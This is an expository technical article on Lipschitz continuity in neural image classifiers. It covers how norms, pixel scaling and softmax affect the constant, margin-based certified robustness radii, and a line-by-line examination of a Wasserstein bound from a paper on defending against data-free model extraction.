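# Lipschitz continuity of neural image classifiers as an assumption in robustness and model extraction analyses

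## What does it mean for an image classifier to be L-Lipschitz?

Lipschitz continuity limits how fast a function can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. The condition is named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) identifies an early form of it in his 1864 study of Fourier series. About a decade later, he used the condition to work out when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

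An image classifier is a function that takes an image, as a list of pixel values, and returns a list of scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Two areas of theory assume that such classifiers are L-Lipschitz. The first is adversarial robustness, which concerns small changes to an image, deliberately chosen to make a classifier err. Researchers use the assumption to certify a distance within which no change can alter the prediction. The second is model extraction, in which an attacker queries a deployed model (the target) and trains a copy (the clone) on its answers. Here researchers use the assumption to bound how far the clone can differ from the target on images the attacker never submitted. A typical example from the extraction work is a theorem in *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defences against extraction. The theorem applies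 when target and clone are each L-Lipschitz in their input, and its statement gives no value for L.

### The constant and its domain

Write $f$ for the score function, which takes an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values to $K$ scores, and let $\mathcal X$ be the set of images under consideration. Then $f$ is L-Lipschitz on $\mathcal X$ if

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\beta \;\le\; L\,\|x-y\|_\alpha \qquad\text{for all } x,y\in\mathcal X .$$

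The subscripts show which norm, or rule for measuring length, is used on each side. The Euclidean norm $\ell_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\ell_1$ is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest absolute value.

If the inequality holds for L = 5, it also holds for any larger L, such as L = 50. The *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest valid L, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018) define it in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, use the term for any valid L but add that the smallest is the one of interest. A proof can use any valid L, but its conclusion gets weaker as L grows.

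Lipschitz continuity is stronger than ordinary continuity. The square root of $t$ is continuous between 0 and 1, but its slope grows without limit near 0, so no L works on that interval. The constant also depends on the domain. The function $t^2$ has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, but its smallest constant is 2 between 0 and 1, and 1.2 between 0.4 and 0.6.

The constant depends on $\mathcal X$. It is *global* when $\mathcal X$ is the whole input space and *local* when $\mathcal X$ is a smaller region. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses a small $\ell_\infty$ ball around a single image as the region. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) use the part of input space where the data lie, plus its neighbourhood, and call the result the effective Lipschitz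 constant. A local constant never exceeds the global one and may be far smaller. It is enough for a guarantee about one image if the region contains every altered version of the image that the guarantee covers.

*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) defines a weaker property, calling a model locally Lipschitz if every input has a neighbourhood on which some finite constant works. The function $t^2$ is locally Lipschitz on the real line, although no single constant works for the whole line. On a closed and bounded set, such as the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a standard compactness argument shows that a locally Lipschitz model has one finite constant for the whole set, but it doesn't show how large that constant is.

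### The constant as a largest slope

Checking every pair of images is hopeless, but there is an equivalent description that needs only one image at a time. The Jacobian $J_f(x)$ is the table of partial derivatives of the $K$ scores with respect to the $d$ pixel values. For a tiny change $v$ in the image, the scores change by approximately $J_f(x)v$. The Jacobian norm $\|J_f(x)\|$ is the largest factor by which this table stretches any $v$, and so is the slope of the network at $x$ in its steepest direction. If $f$ is differentiable and the domain is open and convex, then

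$$L=\sup_{x\in\mathcal X}\|J_f(x)\| .$$

One half of this is immediate. Two images a tiny step apart in the steepest direction already show a ratio close to the Jacobian norm, so L cannot be smaller than the slope at any point. For the other half, go in a straight line from $x$ to $y$ and add up the small changes along the way:

$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J_f\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt .$$

Along each part of the straight line from $x$ to $y$, the classifier's output changes by at most the largest slope times the length of that part, so the total change is at most the largest slope times $\|x-y\|$.

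The line has to stay inside $\mathcal X$, which is guaranteed if $\mathcal X$ is convex, because a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Khromov and Singh state the formula without this condition, but it can fail when $\mathcal X$ is not convex. For example, take two separate balls with a gap of 0.1 between them, and a function equal to 0 on one ball and 1 on the other. Its slope is zero everywhere on its domain, but its Lipschitz constant is 1/0.1 = 10. Natural photographs do not form a convex set either, since the image halfway between a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry is not a natural photograph. The largest slope over photographs therefore need not be a valid L for pairs of photographs.

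A ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, because the ReLU function, $\max(0,t)$, has a kink at zero. Scaman and Virmaux appeal to Rademacher's theorem, by which a locally Lipschitz function is differentiable except on a set of zero volume. For the points in that set, Jordan and Dimakis, in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), use a generalised Jacobian, which consists of the limits of Jacobians at nearby differentiable points and all weighted averages of those limits. A weighted average of matrices cannot have a larger norm than the largest norm among them, so the search for the largest slope can skip the kinks, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out.

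A linear classifier shows the formula at work. Take an image of two pixels, two classes, and scores

$$f(x)=Wx+b,\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian is $W$ at every image, so the offset $b$ does not affect the Lipschitz constant. For Euclidean distance, the constant is the spectral norm of $W$, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^{\top}W$. The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so L = √45 ≈ 6.71. This is the largest possible ratio of score change to image change, and most directions give a smaller ratio. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 moves the image by 0.141 and changes the scores by 0.3 and 0.9, a distance of 0.949, so the ratio is 6.71. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 and darkening the second by 0.1 moves the image the same distance, but the scores move by only 0.316, a ratio of 2.24.

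### What a reported value leaves open

The constant of the same matrix depends on the norms used. Gouk and colleagues give the constant of a linear layer as the largest sum of absolute values in any column when both norms are $\ell_1$, and in any row when both are $\ell_\infty$. For $W$ these are 7 and 9, compared with 6.71 in $\ell_2$. Reporting "L = 7" therefore means little without the input norm, the output norm, the pixel scale and the output concerned. For real images, these choices can change the constant by orders of magnitude.

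The input norm does the most damage. For any change $v$ to an image with $d$ values,

$$\|v\|_\infty\le\|v\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|v\|_\infty .$$

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. If a network has constant L for $\ell_2$ inputs, its constant for $\ell_\infty$ inputs is between L and 55.4L. It is L for a score that depends on a single pixel value and 55.4L for a score that weights all 3,072 values equally. At the usual ImageNet size of 150,528 values, the upper limit is 388L. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels out of 255 moves the image by 0.031 in $\ell_\infty$ and 1.74 in $\ell_2$.

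Pixel scale is easier to overlook, because it hides in the preprocessing. Many pipelines take pixel values from 0 to 1, subtract a mean $\mu$, and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$ before the network proper begins. If $g$ is the network on these standardised inputs, the classifier on actual pixels is $f(x)=g((x-\mu)/\sigma)$. A pixel change of $v$ reaches $g$ as a change of $v/\sigma$, so

$$L_f=\frac{L_g}{\sigma}.$$

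If pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale are normalised with standard deviation σ = 0.25 before entering the network $g$, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the original pixels is four times that of $g$. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, dividing the constant of $g$ by the smallest one gives an upper bound. Measuring pixels in grey levels from 0 to 255, instead of on the 0-to-1 scale, divides the constant by 255.

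These factors compound, so the same network can have very different Lipschitz constants. Suppose someone measures L = 10 for $g$ in $\ell_2$, on inputs standardised with σ = 0.25. In pixel units, the constant is 40 for $\ell_2$ changes and could be anything from 40 to about 2,217 for $\ell_\infty$ changes to a CIFAR image.

Measuring the change in the scores by $\ell_\infty$ instead of $\ell_2$ can lower the constant by a factor of up to √K, about 3.2 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand. The constant also depends on which output is measured. For the two-pixel classifier above, the pair of scores has constant 6.71 in $\ell_2$. The first score alone has constant 3 and the second 6.40, since the constant of a single linear score is the length of its row. The margin, the winning score minus the runner-up's, matters more than any of these because the prediction changes when the margin reaches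 zero. Where the second class leads, the margin in this example has slope (1, 5) and so constant √26 ≈ 5.10. The figure 6.71 alone would give only an upper bound of √2 × 6.71 ≈ 9.49 on the margin's constant, because the two scores might move in opposite directions.

### Logits, probabilities and labels

The scores so far are *logits*, real numbers without any fixed range. Most classifiers then pass them through softmax, which turns logits $z$ into probabilities $s$:

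$$s_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad
\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}s_i(1-s_i), & i=j\\ -s_i s_j, & i\neq j.\end{cases}$$

Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$, which follows from a bound on its Jacobian. In row $i$, the diagonal entry is $s_i(1-s_i)$, and the absolute values of the other entries also sum to $s_i(1-s_i)$. The row's absolute sum is therefore $2s_i(1-s_i)$, which is at most 1/2, with equality at $s_i=1/2$. The matrix is symmetric, so the same bound holds for its columns. A matrix's spectral norm is at most the square root of its largest absolute row sum times its largest absolute column sum, so the Jacobian's spectral norm is at most 1/2 for any logits. Since the set of all logit vectors is convex, the slope formula gives 1/2 as a Lipschitz constant for softmax.

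Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that 1/2 is the smallest Lipschitz constant for softmax in every $\ell_p$ norm. With two classes at equal probability, the slope in $\ell_2$ is exactly 1/2. With more classes, the slope approaches 1/2 as two of them equally share nearly all the probability, but never reaches it. Many earlier papers, including one by Gouk and colleagues, use 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. If the classifier multiplies its logits by a factor λ before softmax, the constant becomes λ/2.

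If the logits have Lipschitz constant L, the probabilities have constant at most L/2. At a particular image, the probabilities can change much more slowly than this bound allows. Where the top class has probability 0.99, the absolute values in each row of the softmax Jacobian sum to at most 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02, so logits with a slope of 100 produce probabilities with a slope of at most 2. Softmax saturates when probabilities are near 0 or 1, which makes them flat even if the logits are steep. A small slope measured on a confident classifier's probabilities is therefore weak evidence that its logits are stable.

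The theorem in *MISLEADER* specifies neither a norm nor a pixel scale. Elsewhere in the paper, Cheng and colleagues use the same symbol for the target model's logits, which they feed into softmax during training, and for the answers a customer receives, which may already be probabilities. Anyone who wants to give L a numerical value must first choose a norm, a pixel scale, and whether the model outputs logits or probabilities.

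As Brau and colleagues observe, the predicted label cannot be a Lipschitz function of the image unless every image gets the same label. On a straight line from an image the classifier labels "cat" to one it labels "dog", the label must switch somewhere, so two images with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. If a label is written as a vector with 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, any two different labels are √2 apart in $\ell_2$, so the ratio of label distance to image distance has no upper limit. When people speak of a Lipschitz classifier, they mean one whose scores are Lipschitz.

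This argument technically fails for stored images, because image files use whole grey levels. Two different images are therefore always at least 1/255 apart on the 0-to-1 scale, and every label function on this finite set of images is Lipschitz with a constant of at most 255√2, about 361. This bound is useless, however, because it allows even the smallest possible change to an image to flip the label.

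The difference between scores and labels matters for model extraction in two ways. First, an attacker may receive only the name of the winning class instead of full probability vectors, and the Lipschitz assumption then concerns scores that the attacker never sees. Second, success is usually measured by comparing labels. Dissanayake and Dutta judge a clone by its *fidelity*, the share of reference inputs on which clone and target predict the same class. Jagielski and colleagues, in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which compares the clone's predictions with the true labels; a clone with high fidelity repeats the target's mistakes. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best clone reached only 93.4% fidelity, even though the attacker had all the training data and hyperparameters.

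A clone's scores can be close to the target's even when the two models assign different labels. In a choice between "cat" and "dog", if the target gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and the clone gives it 0.49, they differ by only two percentage points but disagree on the label. If they give 0.99 and 0.60, their scores are far apart but they agree on the label. A Lipschitz argument showing that the clone's scores are close to the target's is therefore relevant to fidelity only where the target's margin is larger than the remaining difference in scores.

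### A finite constant is nearly free

Almost all neural image classifiers are L-Lipschitz for some finite L. An affine layer computes $Wx+b$, and its $\ell_2$ constant is the spectral norm of $W$, which is finite because $W$ has finitely many finite entries. The same holds for a convolution, which is also multiplication by a matrix because each output is a weighted sum of inputs. ReLU and max-pooling have constant 1. Gouk and colleagues give the rules for combining layers. A $k_1$-Lipschitz function followed by a $k_2$-Lipschitz function is $k_1k_2$-Lipschitz, and a residual block, which adds its input back to its output, has constant at most $1+k$ if the layers inside it have constant $k$. Applying these rules to a network of any fixed depth gives a finite upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, though usually a very loose one.

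A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a fixed affine map on each. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the matrices of these maps, so it is finite. Brau and colleagues remark that Lipschitz continuity is not rare, since every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has it.

A convolutional classifier remains Lipschitz after any number of training steps because its weights stay finite. This holds even for a network that has memorised random labels, or one whose every prediction an attacker can change with an invisible change to the image. Assuming that a convolutional classifier is L-Lipschitz for some unspecified L therefore rules out no convolutional classifier.

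When a classifier outputs probabilities, an L-Lipschitz bound is informative only if L is small enough. For any network, two probability vectors are at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart in $\ell_2$, so for images 0.5 apart, the bound improves on this limit only if L is below 2.83. For the most distant pairs of CIFAR images, which are 55.4 apart on the 0-to-1 scale, L would have to be below about 0.026.

Rescaling a network can make its Lipschitz constant small without making it more robust, though. Dividing the weights and biases of the last layer by 1,000 divides every logit, and the Lipschitz constant of the logits, by the same factor. The probabilities flatten towards 1/K, and their Lipschitz constant shrinks too. The predicted labels stay the same, and the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Because the margins between logits also shrink by a factor of 1,000, the ratio of margin to Lipschitz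 constant doesn't change, and a proof about predictions has to use this ratio.

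## How does a Lipschitz constant give a robustness guarantee?

To change a classifier's prediction, an attacker has to reduce the margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits, to zero. The Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the margin can shrink as the image changes. Dividing the margin by this bound gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted class.

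### The margin certificate

Let $c$ be the class that the classifier predicts for image $x$, let $m(x)=f_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}f_j(x)$ be the margin, and suppose the logits are L-Lipschitz with $\ell_2$ on both sides. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image. Write $a=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ for the resulting change in the logits, so that $\|a\|_2\le L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead of class $c$ over a rival $j$ changes by $a_c-a_j$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

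$$|a_c-a_j|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a_c^2+a_j^2}\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|a\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Each difference of two logits is therefore $\sqrt2L$-Lipschitz. The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, where the top logit falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. Since the lead over every rival starts at $m(x)$ or more,

$$f_c(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta)\;\ge\; m(x)-\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

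and the right-hand side stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2\;<\;r(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove essentially this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The proof does not depend on how $\delta$ arose, so the guarantee covers sensor noise and attacks not yet invented. Brau and colleagues generalize the result to any $\ell_p$ norm, using the same norm for inputs and outputs and replacing $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1-1/p}$. This factor is 1 for $\ell_1$ and 2 for $\ell_\infty$.

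For a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 4, the certified radius is 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 if L = 1 and 0.028 if L = 100. Changing all 3,072 values of the image by one grey level out of 255 moves it by √3072/255 ≈ 0.217, so the guarantee for L = 1 covers a change of 13 grey levels in every value at once. With L = 100, it doesn't cover a change of one level in every value, but it still ensures that changing any 50 values by one level each won't change the predicted class.

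The guarantee is only that the prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, if the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate shows that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if its prediction is both certified and correct.

### Why only the ratio matters

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant λ multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by λ, so the rescaling described earlier cancels out of the certified radius:

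$$\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt2\,\lambda L}=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

A margin of 4 with L = 100 gives the same radius as a margin of 0.04 with L = 1. It is easy to bring a known L down to 1 by dividing the network's outputs by L, but this shrinks the margins by the same factor and leaves the radius unchanged. A larger radius requires larger margins at L = 1, which are hard to achieve.

Tsuzuku and colleagues apply the certificate to the logits because applying it to the softmax probabilities would give a smaller radius. If the logits have Lipschitz constant $L$, the probabilities have constant at most $L/2$, and a logit margin of $m$ becomes a probability margin of at most $\tanh(m/2)$. With $L/2$ as the constant, the radius computed from the probabilities is at most $\sqrt2\tanh(m/2)/L$. For a margin of 4 this is $1.36/L$, less than half of the $2.83/L$ computed from the logits. It can never exceed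 $1.41/L$, however confident the classifier is.

### Bounding the margin directly

The factor $\sqrt2L$ is often pessimistic. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, explain why: the argument allows for every change in the scores of length up to $L\|\delta\|$, but many of those changes don't correspond to any permitted change in the image. A tighter certificate uses a separate constant $L_{cj}$ for each difference $f_c-f_j$:

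$$r(x)=\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_{cj}} .$$

Suppose the second class leads by 1 in the earlier two-pixel linear classifier, where L ≈ 6.71. The basic certificate gives a radius of 1/9.49 ≈ 0.105. The difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant √26, so the pairwise certificate gives 1/√26 ≈ 0.196, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows that the pairwise certificate is exact for every linear classifier. For deep networks, it gives only a lower bound on the distance.

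In either version, the number in the denominator has to be an upper bound on the true constant. An underestimate makes the radius too large and the guarantee false. A loose upper bound keeps the guarantee true but shrinks the radius. This is why *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) treats L as a useful robustness certificate only if the bound is tight.

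### The local certificate

The proof above compares $x$ only with images at most the certified distance away, so the constant doesn't have to hold anywhere else. Hein and Andriushchenko build their theorem on this. For classifiers with continuous derivatives, let

$$L_{cj}(x,R)=\max_{\|y-x\|_2\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_2$$

be the steepest slope of the lead over class $j$ within distance $R$ of the image. The certified radius is then

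$$r(x)=\max_{R>0}\;\min\Big\{R,\;\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_{cj}(x,R)}\Big\}.$$

The proof integrates the slope along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which lies entirely inside the ball of radius $R$. The minimum includes $R$ because a constant that holds on the ball may not hold outside it.

Without that cap, the formula can certify a radius that is too large. For example, a margin might stay at 4 until the image has moved by 0.1, then drop to zero over the next 0.01. The slope is zero on the ball of radius 0.1, so dividing the margin by it would give an infinite radius, although the true distance to the boundary is 0.11. With the cap, the formula certifies 0.1. Extending the ball to 0.11 includes the drop, where the slope is 400, and reduces the certificate to 4/400 = 0.01. The best $R$ is therefore a compromise, since a bigger ball raises the cap but can only raise the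 local constant, never lower it.

The same example shows why the slope at the image itself isn't enough to guarantee robustness. The slope is zero there, but the prediction flips at a distance of 0.11. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that small gradients have given defenders a false sense of security for this reason.

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that local constants are preferable to a global one. An ideally robust classifier would have nearly constant scores over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The transitions would make its global constant huge, while the local constant around most images would be tiny. In their experiments with one-hidden-layer networks trained without regularisation, the guarantee from a global constant averaged 69% of the local one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 22% on CIFAR-10. The figure was lowest, at 13%, on CIFAR-10 with dropout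 (randomly switching off units during training).

Part of that gap probably arises because they bounded the global constant by multiplying the norms of the two layers, which can overshoot the true value. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead estimated both constants of a small convolutional network from the largest gradients they could find, and using the local constant improved the guarantee by a factor of only 1.13. That figure isn't conclusive either, since a search for large gradients may miss the steepest point.

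Local constants also take more computation. A global bound has to be computed only once, before the network is put to use, whereas a local bound has to be recomputed for every new image (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*).

### A large constant does not show that an image is fragile

If L is small compared with the margin, the image is provably robust, but a large L doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on adversarial examples in deep image classifiers, makes both points about computed upper bounds on L, which may be much too high. Both also hold when L is known exactly.

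One reason the global certificate can be smaller than the distance an attacker needs is that L is the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, which may occur far from the image. If the drop in the earlier example began 5 units from the image instead of 0.1, the global constant and the certificate of 0.01 would stay the same, but an attacker would have to move the image by more than 5 units.

Direction matters as well. Consider two pixels and two logits,

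$$f_1(x)=100x_1+x_2,\qquad f_2(x)=100x_1-x_2 .$$

Changing the first pixel moves both logits by the same amount, so it can never change the prediction, but the logits' sensitivity to this pixel raises L to 141.4. At an image with $x_2=2$, the margin is 4 and the certificate from L is 4/(√2 × 141.4) = 0.02. The true distance to the boundary is 2, which is 100 times as large. The logits are equally steep at every point, so a local value of L would not improve the certificate. The pairwise constant is 2, which gives a certificate of 4/2 = 2, equal to the true distance.

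This can happen in any classifier, because adding the same function to every logit leaves the predictions, softmax probabilities and margins unchanged. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't change either, so ordinary training doesn't directly penalize a large common component. Subtracting the average logit from every logit removes this component, can't increase L, and leaves each margin unchanged. In the example, L falls to √2 and the basic certificate becomes exact.

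Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each source of pessimism contributes in their small network after ordinary training. They compared four quantities:

$$\frac{m}{L_{\text{bound}}}\;\le\;\frac{m}{L_{\text{global}}}\;\le\;\frac{m}{L_{\text{local}}}\;\le\;\text{smallest adversarial perturbation}.$$

Here $L_{\text{bound}}$ is the computed upper bound, and all the constants in this experiment refer to the tighter, pairwise form of the certificate. From left to right, the estimated gaps were factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation found by DeepFool, an attack that searches for a short route to the decision boundary, was 0.97. The certificate therefore understated the robust radius by a factor of about 80, and the computed bound alone accounts for a factor of 40. These are estimates, since DeepFool may miss the shortest perturbation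 and the two middle quantities depend on gradients found by a search.

A network can have a large margin at an image and still change its prediction after a small perturbation. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero and the label flips within a distance of about 0.07. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of only 0.34 at the same image gives a certified radius of about 0.24, so no perturbation smaller than that can change the label.

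The flip also puts a lower bound on L. Losing a margin of 10.2 over a distance of 0.07 requires an average slope of about 146, so L for that ResNet-56's logits must be at least 146/√2 ≈ 103. A successful attack thus proves that L is large relative to the margin, but an attack can still fail when L is large.

### Using the certificate in training

Ordinary training does little to improve the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. Once a network classifies an image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a factor above 1 reduces the cross-entropy loss on that image, but the certified radius stays the same.

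Lipschitz-margin training, introduced by Tsuzuku and colleagues, trains a network to increase its margins relative to its Lipschitz constant L. The user chooses a target radius $\rho$. At each step, the algorithm estimates an upper bound on L, adds $\sqrt2\rho L$ to every logit except the true class's, and calculates the loss from these altered logits. The true class then has the highest logit only if its original margin exceeds $\sqrt2\rho L$, which is the condition for a certified radius above $\rho$. The network can't meet this condition by scaling up its logits, because the margin and $\sqrt2\rho L$ grow at the same rate. If $\rho$ is too large, the best the network can do is give every image the same scores, which makes it stable but useless as a classifier.

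In the small network, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation of 0.97 that had fooled the ordinary network. The median ratio between the size of the perturbation found by attack and the certified radius fell to 1.72. A radius of 1.02 guarantees much less against attackers who may change every pixel a little, because it covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of only up to 0.036. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that a verification method that needs more computation had achieved 0.1 for most images with the same architecture.

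The gains were smaller on a 16-layer residual network for photographs of house numbers. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.3% with ordinary weight decay to 96.4%, while accuracy under an attack of $\ell_2$ size 0.5 rose from 21% to 55%. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images, far below the attack size of 0.5. With a modified architecture and a target of 0.1, the median certified radius exceeded 0.08 and accuracy dropped to 86%.

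Leino and colleagues later built the test into the classifier. Their network has an additional output meaning "not certified", whose score is the highest value any other class could reach, relative to the top class, after a perturbation of the chosen size. If an ordinary class still scores highest, the prediction is guaranteed not to change under perturbations up to that size. Training counts the additional output as wrong for every image, which discourages unnecessary steepness.

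They also prove a result that weakens the case for local constants. If a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of images at radius $\varepsilon$, then there is another classifier that gives those images the same labels and certifies all of them with its global constant. In the two-class case, any two certified images with different labels must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise the $\varepsilon$-balls around them would share a point that needed both labels. The new classifier's boundary can therefore run halfway between the differently labelled images, and its score can be the distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score is 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value exceeds $\varepsilon$ at every image in the set.

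A huge global constant therefore comes from the particular function that training found and isn't needed to separate those images. But the theorem covers only the images in the finite set, and a boundary drawn halfway between them may misclassify new ones. Leino and colleagues add that training may not find such a function, and even if it does, the computable upper bound on its constant may be too loose to certify anything.

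## What does the assumption prove about a clone trained on synthetic queries?

A robustness certificate compares one classifier's scores on two nearby images. In model extraction, the attacker trains a clone on one collection of images and wants it to match the target classifier on another. If the clone and the target are both L-Lipschitz and the collections are close together, the clone's average error can't differ much between the two collections.

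In data-free extraction the collections may be far apart, since the attacker has no suitable images and has to synthesise them. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, together with the clone. The target classifies each generated image. The clone learns to reproduce the target's outputs, while the generator learns to produce images on which the two models' outputs differ, and training alternates between them until the attacker runs out of queries. Adjusting the generator requires the slope of this difference with respect to the image. The attacker can't compute the target's part of that slope, so it is estimated from the target's outputs on slightly altered images. With 20 million queries, the clone reached 0.92 times the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021)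 ran the same attack with the same number of queries and got a clone accuracy of 80.6%.

### The theorem

Theorem 2 of *MISLEADER*, by Cheng and colleagues, compares the clone's performance on real and generated images. Let $P$ be the distribution of real images, $Q$ the distribution of generated ones, $f_t$ the target and $f_s$ the clone. A loss $\ell(a,b)$ measures the disagreement between two outputs, and the clone's expected loss on real images is

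$$R_P=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(f_t(x),f_s(x))\big],$$

with $R_Q$ defined in the same way for generated images. The theorem assumes that both models are L-Lipschitz and that the loss is jointly ρ-Lipschitz in its two arguments:

$$|\ell(a,b)-\ell(a',b')|\;\le\;\rho\,\big(\|a-a'\|_1+\|b-b'\|_1\big).$$

The conclusion is

$$|R_P-R_Q|\;\le\;2\rho L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

(The theorem's text calls the target $f_s$, but the proof uses $f_t$. The slip doesn't affect the argument.)

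$W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, define it through couplings. A coupling $\pi$ is a joint distribution over pairs of images in which the first image follows $P$ and the second follows $Q$, and

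$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\|x-y\| .$$

In an example with single-pixel images, half the real images are black (0) and half are white (1), while a third of the generated images are black, a third mid-grey (0.5) and a third white. The optimal plan moves a sixth of the total mass from black to grey and another sixth from white to grey, each over a distance of 0.5, so $W_1=1/6$. If ρ = L = 1, the clone's expected losses on the two collections differ by at most 1/3.

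The theorem requires a fixed distribution $Q$, but a generator changes throughout an attack, so $Q$ can be the distribution of the final generator's images or the mixture of all the images submitted. Both losses are expectations, so an attacker who knows only the average loss on a finite set of queries needs a further argument to bound $R_Q$.

### The proof, line by line

Write $h(x)=\ell(f_t(x),f_s(x))$ for the loss at one image. The proof uses a transport map, a rule $T$ that sends each real image to one generated image so that the images $T(x)$ have distribution $Q$. Averaging $h$ over generated images is then the same as averaging $h(T(x))$ over real ones, and

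$$\begin{aligned}
|R_P-R_Q| &= \big|\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[h(x)-h(T(x))]\big|\\
&\le \mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,|h(x)-h(T(x))|\\
&\le \rho\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[\|f_t(x)-f_t(T(x))\|_1+\|f_s(x)-f_s(T(x))\|_1\big]\\
&\le 2\rho L\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\|x-T(x)\| .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. The constant ρ in the third line comes from the condition on the loss. The last line uses L once for the target and once for the clone, which gives the factor 2. If $T$ minimizes the average distance the mass moves, the remaining average is $W_1$.

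With separate constants $L_t$ for the target and $L_s$ for the clone, the same steps give the bound $\rho(L_t+L_s)W_1$. A defender can keep $L_t$ small but cannot control $L_s$, because the attacker chooses and trains the clone.

The weak point is the transport map, which need not exist. In the one-pixel example, a map must send all the black images to a single shade, so it can reach at most two of the three generated shades. A map in the other direction also fails, because no combination of thirds adds up to a half. The same problem can arise with real data, because stored images have whole-number grey levels and their distributions are therefore discrete.

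A coupling solves the problem because it can split the mass at one image between several destinations. For any coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$,

$$R_P-R_Q=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}[h(x)-h(y)],$$

since the first image in each pair follows $P$ and the second follows $Q$. The remaining lines go through with $y$ in place of $T(x)$, and taking the infimum over couplings gives $W_1$. The theorem is therefore true as stated, provided its two Lipschitz conditions hold. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) uses a coupling in this way to prove a similar bound on the difference between a model's losses on two distributions.

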